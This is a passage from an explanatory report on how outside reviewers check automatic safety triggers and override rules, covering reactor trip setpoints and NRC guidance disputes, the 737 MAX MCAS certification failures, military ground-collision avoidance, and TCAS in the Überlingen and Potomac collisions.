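| Safety limit | 189 bar |
| Highest pressure in the simulated accidents | 183 bar |
| Analytical limit, where the simulation assumes the trip starts | 168 bar |
| Instrument uncertainty | 2 bar |
| Limiting setpoint | 166 bar |
| Setpoint the plant uses, with 1 bar of extra margin | 165 bar |
| Normal pressure | 155 bar |

The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, 2021) describes one acceptable way to do this. It endorses a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under the standard, each random error must meet a "95/95" criterion, which means the engineers have 95% confidence that the stated range covers at least 95% of the errors. If they have too little data, they may use a bounding estimate and treat it as if it met the criterion, provided they document its basis. A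 reviewer who sees only the final 2 bar cannot tell how much of it comes from measurement and how much from judgement, so she should ask for the separate terms.

Technicians later check where each channel would actually trip. The guide calls for limits on both sides of the expected value, because a large drift, even in the safe direction, may indicate a faulty instrument. Engineers should estimate drift on the high side when calculating the setpoint, to leave enough margin, but on the low side when deciding how much drift to tolerate in a test, or a failing instrument may pass.

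If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the rule also requires the plant's licensee to shut it down, notify the NRC and record the cause. The reactor may not restart until the NRC authorises it. The rule exempts fuel reprocessing plants from shutdown where stopping "would further reduce the margin of safety", but it has no such exemption for reactors.

The licensee must submit a summary of the reasons for its specifications, but one weakness is that those reasons do not become part of the specifications, so only the number is binding. At Louisville, engineers copied a relief system when nobody had recorded the reasoning behind the original. A nuclear plant should at least have the reasoning on file, though an engineer who later changes the number still has to look for it.

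### A disagreement over the margin

The NRC's present guide replaced a stricter draft, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, which the agency published in 2014 and later abandoned. Paul Rebstock, an NRC engineer, was its technical lead. The 2014 draft drew more than 600 comments from 11 groups and individuals, including reactor makers and the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The ISA then revised its standard, and the NRC decided to endorse the revision instead. Rebstock formally declined to concur, objecting to two aspects of the new draft.

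The agency considered his objection and made no changes, but it published papers he had cited. One of them, in NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, is a reply to the 2014 comments that was written around 2015 but never issued. It is marked on the front as having no regulatory significance, but it is the clearest account of what the engineers were arguing about.

One argument was over how to read the 95/95 criterion. If 95% of errors fall within the uncertainty range, 5% fall outside it, half of them on each side. Only errors in one direction make the trip late, so subtracting the full range from the analytical limit leaves a 2.5% chance that a given channel trips too late. Some commenters argued that the criterion allows 5%, so the margin for random error could shrink from 1.96 standard deviations to 1.645.

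On the invented reactor, this would raise the limiting setpoint by only about 0.27 bar but double the chance that any one channel trips late. When a trip requires two of four channels to agree, it is late only if at least three channels are late. If their errors are independent, the chance of that rises from about 6 in 100,000 to 48 in 100,000. The unissued reply gives the increase as a factor of about 7.85 and calls it "too large for casual acceptance".

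Some commenters also had a reasonable concern that strict statistics could require such large margins that plants would trip needlessly, or even that the setpoint would fall within the range of normal operation. The reply conceded that 95/95 was a goal rather than a requirement and that engineers could use the best data available if they explained why. But it rejected the smaller margin because, under the industry's own standard, engineers were supposed to subtract the whole uncertainty. The 2018 version of the standard has the same formula.

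In its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021), the NRC defended the 95/95 criterion partly by pointing out that plants have redundant channels. The argument holds up to a point, since even 48 late trips in 100,000 is few, and a trip slightly beyond the analytical limit need not breach the safety limit. But, as with the vessel's sensors, it depends on the channels being independent. If one badly calibrated gauge gives all four channels the same error, the chance of a late trip is 2.5% even with the full margin, about 400 times what it would be if their errors were independent. Shared errors therefore matter far more than the dispute over 0.27 bar.

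The engineers also disagreed about how to add up an instrument's drift between calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer states that an instrument drifts by up to 0.25% in six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the drift continues in the same direction, the straight sum is 1%. If the drift in each six-month period is independent, the square-root method gives 0.5%. The unissued reply made the straight sum the default unless a plant could justify another method, because the square-root result depends on how one divides the time. For example, a drift of 1% a year, restated as 0.5% every six months, would come out at only 0.71% a year.

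Data from real instruments could help settle this. According to an anonymous commenter, a member of the NRC's advisory committee asked in November 2019 why the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body that had studied drift for years, could not share its data with the agency's staff. The institute's representative answered that non-disclosure agreements covered the raw data. The NRC replied that the choice of data lay outside the guide's scope. That is a poor answer for anyone outside the industry who wants to check a setpoint, because they can see the method but not some of the best evidence for the numbers.

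### What the public comments changed

The NRC gave the public 30 days to comment on the new draft instead of the usual 60. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2020), the notice that opened the consultation, explained that the agency had already discussed related guidance with interested parties, was endorsing the standard without exceptions, and expected few significant comments. The NRC received 24 submissions, 21 of them anonymous, and several were highly technical.

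One commenter complained that the short period put people outside the process at a disadvantage. The NRC answered that the ISA's procedure gives the public a chance to comment on its standards. Several others wanted the guide to cover errors that digital equipment introduces, such as rounding. The staff replied that the standard already requires plants to account for all errors, and that a separate ISA document covers digital ones in depth. But the NRC does not endorse that document. In response to two comments, the agency replaced its paraphrases of the standard with the exact wording.

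The NRC has a vote on the ISA committee that writes the standard, and staff from Westinghouse, which designs reactors, took part in the 2018 revision. A 1995 law generally requires federal agencies to use such standards. This arrangement puts people who know the equipment on the committee, and it can correct mistakes. The NRC once showed that a calculation method in an ISA document did not leave enough margin, and the ISA later removed it. But much of the debate takes place before the public consultation begins, so an outsider with a good objection may be too late, and the NRC is by then judging a text it helped to write.

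### Following a change through the layers of review

Suppose the invented reactor has tripped needlessly several times and its licensee wants to raise the setpoint from 165 to 166 bar. The licensee's engineers redo the uncertainty calculation, and other employees check it. If the setpoint is part of the plant's technical specifications, the licensee must then ask the NRC to amend its licence.

The NRC's staff examine the calculation and can ask for more information. In 2023, Duke Energy answered such questions about a setpoint for high water level in a steam generator. Its application added a tolerance of 1.16% to a setpoint of 75% of the instrument's span and gave 76.16% as the maximum value. The supporting calculation had the opposite inequality sign, which would make 76.16% a minimum. Staff who see only the application could not find such an error.

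The staff can also refuse a request to change a limit. An anonymous commenter on the 2020 draft gave the example of the LaSalle plant in Illinois, whose licensee asked in 2006 to raise the temperature limit on its cooling pond from 100 to 101.5 degrees Fahrenheit. Exceeding this limit does not trip the reactor, but the request raised the same issue. The licensee planned to install more precise thermometers and use the reduced uncertainty to justify a higher limit. The staff concluded that the licensee had not shown that the thermometers were accurate enough. The commenter added that the limit is now 101.25 degrees.

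If the NRC approves a plant's setpoint control programme, including the method of calculation, the licensee can revise setpoints without a licence amendment. This saves time for both the licensee and the NRC, and applying a sound method consistently may be safer than negotiating each setpoint separately. But a later calculation can use the wrong inputs, so somebody outside the company still needs to check a sample of the results. On the invented vessel, the calculation for 48 bar was correct for a cooling failure but did not cover a double dose.

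New technology can call for a fuller review. The NRC's draft guide *Criteria for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* proposed that a plant could stay under its existing standard if it replaced a power supply with an equivalent, but would have to meet the latest standard if it replaced an analogue protection system with a microprocessor-based one. The distinction is sensible because software can introduce shared failures that the old equipment could not have. The 2021 setpoint guide still cites the 1991 edition of the standard as the one in force, not the 2009 edition that the draft would have applied.

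### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews the work of NRC staff. Congress made it a statutory body in 1957. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. The Act requires the committee to review applications to build or operate power reactors. The committee also advises on safety standards, and on licence amendments that the Commission refers to it. Its advice does not bind the Commission, but its reports on applications are public.

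A change from 165 to 166 bar would therefore not normally reach the ACRS. The committee has more influence over the method the engineers use. It has considered Regulatory Guide 1.105 several times, usually with little disagreement. *ACRS Action on Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 2* (Ray, 1983) reported the committee's agreement in a single sentence. *Proposed Revision 3 to the Regulatory Guide 1.105* (Larkins, 1996) reported no objection to publishing a draft of that revision.

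The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999) describes a dispute between Westinghouse and the NRC's staff over which number should count as the legal setting. Westinghouse wanted it to be the setpoint, which technicians control. The staff had chosen the "allowable value", a limit on where technicians may find the setpoint when they retest it. The committee heard both sides, noted that everyone agreed safety was not at stake, and recommended publishing the revision.

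The committee also asked the staff for specific guidance on when less important setpoints could be calculated less rigorously. In the 2021 guide, the staff takes no specific position on the method for setpoints outside the main safety settings. So more than twenty years after the request, the guide still lacked much of what the advisory committee had asked for.

The NRC staff have to engage with the advice. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Draft Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4* records that a subcommittee and then the full committee reviewed guidance on digital safety devices in 2022. The staff answered in writing. A written exchange makes awkward points harder to ignore and lets outsiders see who said what.

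In Britain, a nuclear site licence requires the licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer specified safety matters to it. The licensee appoints the members, at least one of whom must be independent of its operations. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator.

The British committee can discuss a proposal before the company has committed to it, and its members may know the site well. But most of them can be the company's own staff, so the committee as a whole does not meet this report's definition of outside review. The ACRS is independent of the licensee, though not entirely of the regulator that appoints it. Neither committee can forbid a change, but in Britain a company that rejects the committee's advice must explain why to someone with the power to forbid the change.

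### When people interrupt the automatic action

A good setpoint is of little use if the protective action stops halfway. IEEE 603, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it starts. A person must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. This rules out a trip that resets itself, which was the danger described earlier for the invented vessel.

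Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, recounts that engineers voting on the 1980 edition of the standard asked whether it allowed a safety system to stop automatically as part of its normal control. For example, a pump might need to switch off when a tank is full and on again later. The committee revised the wording to make this clear. The standard also allows deliberate human intervention, so it does not prevent an operator from turning off a system that is still needed.

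On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater and shut down automatically within seconds, as it should have. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to inject water.

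The staff soon cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the coolant, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. They took the rising level as a sign that the reactor had too much water, but the core was losing water. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively minor incident if the staff had left the emergency cooling on.

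Staff should be able to stop an automatic safety system, because unnecessary injection can damage a plant and designers cannot foresee every emergency. A better criterion would have allowed the staff to reduce the flow when they had evidence that the core was covered and cool enough, rather than on the pressuriser level alone. An outside reviewer should examine the rule for stopping an override as closely as the rule for starting it.

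In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added 10 CFR 50.54(x), which allows a licensee to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would give adequate protection is immediately apparent. At an operating reactor, a senior licensed member of the control-room staff must approve the departure first. The plant must also report it to the NRC, normally within an hour.

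This permission is also an override criterion, since it passes control from the written rules to a person. It has to be far vaguer than a 165 bar pressure trip because it covers situations that nobody predicted. Outside reviewers cannot test it in advance as they would a pressure trip, but they can check that staff know who may invoke it, practise using it in drills, and keep records that let someone judge the decision later. It might not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the staff misunderstood what was happening.

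At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, staff disabled protections before the emergency began. In April 1986 they were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly supply power as it slowed down. They disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked a trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. The reactor was running at low power and unstable, and when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, its power surged and it exploded.

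Early accounts of the Chernobyl accident put most of the blame on the staff. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The lower ends of the control rods displaced water with graphite, so inserting the withdrawn rods to shut down the reactor could briefly increase the power in part of the core and start a surge.

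The blocked protections are still a good reason to review every bypass before a test. But the worse problem was that the shutdown itself was dangerous in that state, and a reviewer who looked only at the bypasses would have missed it. To find it, she would have had to check what the rods did in their first few seconds of travel from their actual position.

### The American regulator since 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reorganise and to rewrite its regulations and guidance. It called for decisions on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also directed the agency to cut the staff and functions of the ACRS to the legal minimum, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy.

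The government argued that excessive caution also does harm. According to the order, between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. The order blamed the NRC for slow reviews, high fees and attempts to guard against very remote risks without enough regard for the economic and strategic harm of having fewer reactors. This criticism of the NRC parallels the argument about needless overrides.

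In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said the president had given no cause and had acted against the law and long-standing precedent. The White House responded that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a frequent critic of the industry, had already warned that the order would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely.

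The history of the setpoint guide partly supports both sides. The ACRS spent time in 1983 and 1996 on drafts it had no objection to, and a committee that concentrated on new problems might have used that time better. But someone has to decide what counts as new. One of the most useful questions anyone asked, in 2019, was about drift data for instruments that plants had used for decades. If the NRC's staff or leaders choose which issues are noteworthy, they may leave out the ones where they are most comfortable with their own answer.

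The dismissal raises a more general problem, because a commissioner who can lose the job over a disagreement has a reason to avoid one. The dismissal does not show that any particular setpoint has become less safe. Plants still operate under their existing specifications, and only Congress can remove the ACRS's statutory duty to review applications for new power reactors. The order set a November 2026 deadline for the final versions of the new rules. As of 9 July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required a trip to act before the reactor exceeds a safety limit, and the NRC had last amended that section in December 2024, before the order.

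## What does aviation show about reviewing automation that can overrule a pilot?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, leaves much of its safety review to the manufacturer's own engineers, whereas the US nuclear regulator has its own staff examine how a plant arrived at a setpoint. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA left the manufacturer's engineers to review the safety documents for software that could push the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people.

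### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces its origins to a shortage of space under the wing. In 2011 Boeing decided to fit the 737 with larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new Airbus. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

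Certification includes a tight turn at a high angle of attack. When test pilots pulled back on the control column in this turn, the resistance slackened, which the rules do not allow. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they would not solve the problem, and turned to software called MCAS. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier.

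MCAS had all the parts of an override criterion, although Boeing treated it as a handling aid rather than an emergency system. Boeing changed several of those parts during flight testing in 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to correct this.

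| Part of the criterion | First design | Certified design |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantities | Angle of attack and g-force | Angle of attack |
| Speeds at which it acts | High | High and low |
| Largest movement of the stabiliser in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees at low speed |

Air presses less on the stabiliser at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. An aircraft slowing towards a stall in level flight also produces no unusual g-force, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition.

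But the g-force condition had also prevented a false reading from a faulty angle-of-attack sensor from triggering MCAS in level flight, and the certified design lacked that protection. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time, so it could not check a bad reading against the other sensor. The remaining conditions, flaps up and autopilot off, are met on most flights for some time after take-off.

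Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. If a false reading persisted, these movements could add up until the stabiliser was near its limit. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing's revised software, which the FAA accepted in November 2020, compares the two sensors and acts only once for each high reading. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. No one had written a one-page description of the certified version, but a reviewer who read one could have asked for all three changes.

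### How quickly would a pilot react?

Boeing expected pilots to stop a needless MCAS activation before it did harm. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The guidance is for test flights, but the JATR found that manufacturers seemed to use it as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over 1 degree in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome.

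The JATR team found no studies supporting the four seconds. The three-second reaction time dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, an airline pilot may have several alarms sounding at once and not know why. The FAA required manufacturers to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the usual figure without justifying it.

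According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's hazard assessments attributed this to the pilot being unable to stop the aircraft from going too fast. The House staff found that Boeing never shared this with the FAA, its customers or their pilots.

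One slow response in a simulator is weak evidence of how the average pilot would respond. But it took more than twice the assumed time, and it came before a redesign that made delay more dangerous. In the certified version, MCAS could complete its full 2.5-degree movement in ten seconds. A reviewer applying the time-budget test from the invented vessel example would have wanted to know how the slowest pilots performed, as well as typical ones.

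Two of Boeing's other calculations had similar weaknesses. In one, the FAA required the company to show that pilots could still control the aircraft after three seconds of unwanted trim. Boeing used the speed of the ordinary electric trim, 0.2 degrees a second, so it tested a movement of 0.6 degrees. MCAS would have moved the trim 0.81 degrees in the same time.

The second calculation was of the probability of an MCAS failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous", which could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, the analysts multiplied the chance of the failure by one in a thousand, their estimate of the chance that the aircraft would be in a seldom-used part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. This allowed the system to fail a thousand times as often. The JATR noted that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way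 was not standard practice. The multiplication makes sense only if the failure is much less serious in the rest of the range, but both accidents began in the climb after take-off.

### Who saw which version?

In May 2013, Boeing staff met to discuss how to describe MCAS. One of them summarised the concern in an email, writing that there might be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function. Boeing often presented it as an extension of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. The company also considered adding a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, but used the existing speed trim light instead.

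Boeing denies hiding anything. In a letter to the House committee in September 2020, one of its lawyers wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. The House staff accept that Boeing didn't hide MCAS from regulators, but argue that the company played it down. Both accounts can be true, because an FAA engineer who knew that MCAS existed could not assess it without also knowing that it now acted at low speed, relied on one sensor and could move the stabiliser much further than before.

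The JATR concluded that FAA technical staff could not have learned MCAS's inputs or the limits of its authority from the documents Boeing submitted. Many were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The JATR also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left out the detailed assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design.

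Other FAA staff decide what training pilots need. In March 2016, Boeing asked for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual because it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description fitted the original design far better than the one Boeing certified. The removal left the FAA's training board without a full picture of the system, so the board could not judge what pilots should learn about it. Pilots learned nothing about MCAS before the first crash. Boeing's bulletin after the crash did not mention it, and neither did the emergency directive the FAA issued a day after the bulletin.

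Boeing's managers may not have understood the final version either. The House staff concluded that the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

The rules also made reviewers less likely to examine the angle-of-attack sensors. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to reassess only the changes and the areas they affect. MCAS was a change, but the sensors were the same as before and MCAS did not affect them, so the review did not cover them, even though they could now affect MCAS. The JATR team recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rule. This makes the case more troubling, because a reviewer who checked only for compliance would have had little to report.

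Classifying MCAS differently might have exposed the problem. The JATR thought that MCAS and related features might count as a stall identification system. FAA guidance does not accept such a system if a single failure can set it off, and a single failure could set off MCAS.

### Delegation to Boeing's own staff

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a company sets up a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. The company pays them, and the FAA supervises the unit.

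The FAA began by delegating the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit and added more as the project went on. It kept the MCAS safety documents at first, then delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, 24 of them engineers. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of these were new engineers with little experience of aircraft safety.

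The JATR found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA, and suggested that conflicting priorities might be responsible. Those employees also had to try to resolve difficult questions inside Boeing before seeking outside advice. Boeing let them contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify a documented FAA method, and they then had to submit a summary of the conversation to the unit.

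Even so, the JATR wrote that delegating a lot of the work "does not in itself compromise safety", as long as the FAA stays closely involved and supervises it properly. Most aviation authorities delegate, partly because manufacturers employ specialists whom a regulator could not easily hire. The team objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's work on the system was adequate.

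The team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the agency's technical staff had understood MCAS, the team argued, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The team was judging what people would have done, and it had only about five months and no access to the content of Boeing's briefings to FAA staff, but the problem was not obscure.

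The case for delegating safety reviews depends on the regulator keeping the dangerous items for itself, but it has to choose those items before anyone has examined them closely. The FAA delegated review of the MCAS documents when it did not fully understand the system. More FAA engineers would have helped only if someone had also told them about the redesign.

### The reforms and the position in 2026

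Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids the manufacturer to interfere with their work.

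The rule on human responses should prevent another four-second assumption from going unexamined. The duty to disclose is harder to enforce, because the company knows about a late change before the FAA does and has to recognise that the change matters.

The Act also set up a panel of experts to review delegation and safety culture at aircraft makers. The panel's February 2024 report on Boeing made 53 recommendations and described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising the management of its delegated unit. But managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

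The FAA renewed its delegation to Boeing for three years in May 2025. On 20 July 2026, Boeing also regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power the agency had taken back in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The FAA and Boeing had been issuing the certificates in alternate weeks since September 2025. The FAA (2026) based its decision on its findings about production quality, which were comparable over eight months whichever of them issued the certificates.

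The comparison was better evidence than the FAA had when it first tried to restore Boeing's authority. According to the travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, FAA officials made that attempt in August 2023, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on three inspections. The new evidence is still limited, because Boeing presumably knew that the FAA was making the comparison, which may have made its inspectors more careful.

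The comparison also covers only manufacturing. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate and matches its approved design. The review of MCAS failed earlier, during design approval. Comparing alternating weeks on the production line would never have exposed the flaw in MCAS, because every MAX left the factory with the same software.

### Taking control at the last moment

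The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on some military jets, steers a jet away from the ground when the pilot is about to fly into it. Auto GCAS takes far more control from the pilot than MCAS did, and has had much better results.

Auto GCAS uses GPS and terrain data to track how close the aircraft is to the ground. According to Aviation Today (2018), it acts only once the aircraft has passed the point at which a pilot could react. It then flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. A pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so the lack of a response is evidence of an emergency. Billie Flynn, a test pilot who worked on the system, said that extensive testing had supported a figure of 1.5 seconds.

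In the cost formula, waiting raises the probability that the emergency is real, because two seconds earlier the pilot might have been flying low on purpose and about to climb. MCAS did not use this kind of evidence. It acted on a high angle of attack regardless of what the pilots were doing, and it started again after they countered it.

The designers of Auto GCAS had learned from systems that only gave warnings. The US Air Force worked on those systems for a decade, but flying into the ground remained its leading cause of lost aircraft. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) attributes this mainly to the number of needless warnings, which pilots quickly learned to "tune out".

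The designers therefore made the system's first requirement to do no harm, its second to stay out of the pilot's way, and its third to avoid the ground. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system does nothing if it cannot be sure that there is a danger or that it can help. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts preventing needless activations above recovering the aircraft, and argues that good design could virtually eliminate such activations.

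Needless climbs can distract or disorient a pilot and, like needless trips at a plant, tempt people to switch the system off. These risks weigh against climbing in doubtful cases, although the cost formula would seem to favor it because losing a jet and its pilot is far worse than a needless climb. If the system does nothing in a doubtful case, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it. MCAS could do far more harm by acting on a false reading than by staying off.

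The FAA project reports that the F-16 has had no accidents of this kind since the system was introduced. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the system's fourth confirmed save at the time. These accounts include saves but not needless activations, so they support the claim about missed emergencies much better than the claim about nuisances.

The same criterion would be harder to apply to an airliner. A fighter can pull up sharply, so its system can wait. An airliner would have to start climbing earlier, when its pilots might still be about to act, so the system would activate needlessly more often. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans to fit such a system in the near future.

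### When an alert outranks the air traffic controller

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to work out where they are. If one comes too close, pilots first hear a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. The pilots still fly the aircraft, but they train to obey a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instructions.

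RTCA, a standards body that includes industry and government experts, writes the performance standards, and the FAA issues the minimum standard that the equipment must meet. Neither pilots nor airlines set the thresholds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents independently of the FAA, first called for a collision-avoidance system in 1969. The FAA issued its rule requiring one in January 1989, more than two years after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

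For years, the rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when the two conflicted. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

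German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules, then clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. This ranking makes sense because the controller could not see what TCAS had advised. A later version of the software is also better at reversing an advisory during an encounter. The thresholds had worked at Überlingen, since both advisories came in time and would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. A reviewer who studied only when TCAS acts would have missed that the people involved had no common rule about whether to obey TCAS or the controller.

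### The alert that TCAS suppressed over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but they had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They never received a resolution advisory, because the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) blocks those when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concluded that the system had operated as designed and was ineffective.

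The 900-foot limit is a blocking condition like those on the Airbus at Warsaw, and there was once a good reason for it. Early versions of TCAS could not distinguish aircraft in the air from aircraft on the ground, so those queuing for take-off set off resolution advisories in those coming in to land. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these needless alerts. But nobody adjusted the limit, and TCAS's designated successor, ACAS Xa, has the same one.

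The NTSB simulated the Washington flight with ACAS Xa and a limit of 300 feet. Wagner (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. That figure is for one encounter and assumes the crew would have obeyed, which the investigators thought probable because the airline trained its pilots to respond promptly.

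FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the FAA's placement of helicopter routes near a runway approach, its inadequate review of those routes, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, not to the suppressed alert. TCAS is a last resort for when such arrangements fail, but it was off for the final part of every approach at an airport where helicopters pass beneath landing jets.

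The NTSB also found that warning signs had gone unused. Between April 2023 and March 2025, TCAS issued an average of about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other an average of 390 times a month. Nobody was actively monitoring these data for the national safety-analysis programme, and the airline had no access to the proximity records. FAA officials later acknowledged that they had missed the signs. A reviewer should compare activations like these advisories with the original assumptions, though many may have been needless, because TCAS often issues advisories when pilots can already see each other and are keeping a safe distance.

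The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, it asked the FAA to require better traffic displays on sightseeing flights in busy areas. In November 2024, about two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. At the NTSB's hearing on that collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the underlying technology, ADS-B In, much more widely.

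The NTSB was more cautious about the 900-foot limit, asking the FAA to evaluate whether a lower one was feasible and, if so, to require it on new and existing aircraft. Simulating one collision can show whether a lower limit would have prevented it, but not how many crews on ordinary approaches would be needlessly instructed to climb when they were a few hundred feet above the ground.

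## What do rocket ranges, stock markets, clinical trials and road vehicles add?

Other fields divide the writing and checking of criteria differently from aviation. American launch companies write their own rules for destroying a rocket, and a regulator examines them before the flight. Stock exchanges write a common rule for halting trading, which a regulator must approve. Medical researchers ask an outside committee whether to stop a trial. Uber wrote its own emergency braking rule for the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and nobody outside the company had to approve it.

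### Destroying a rocket

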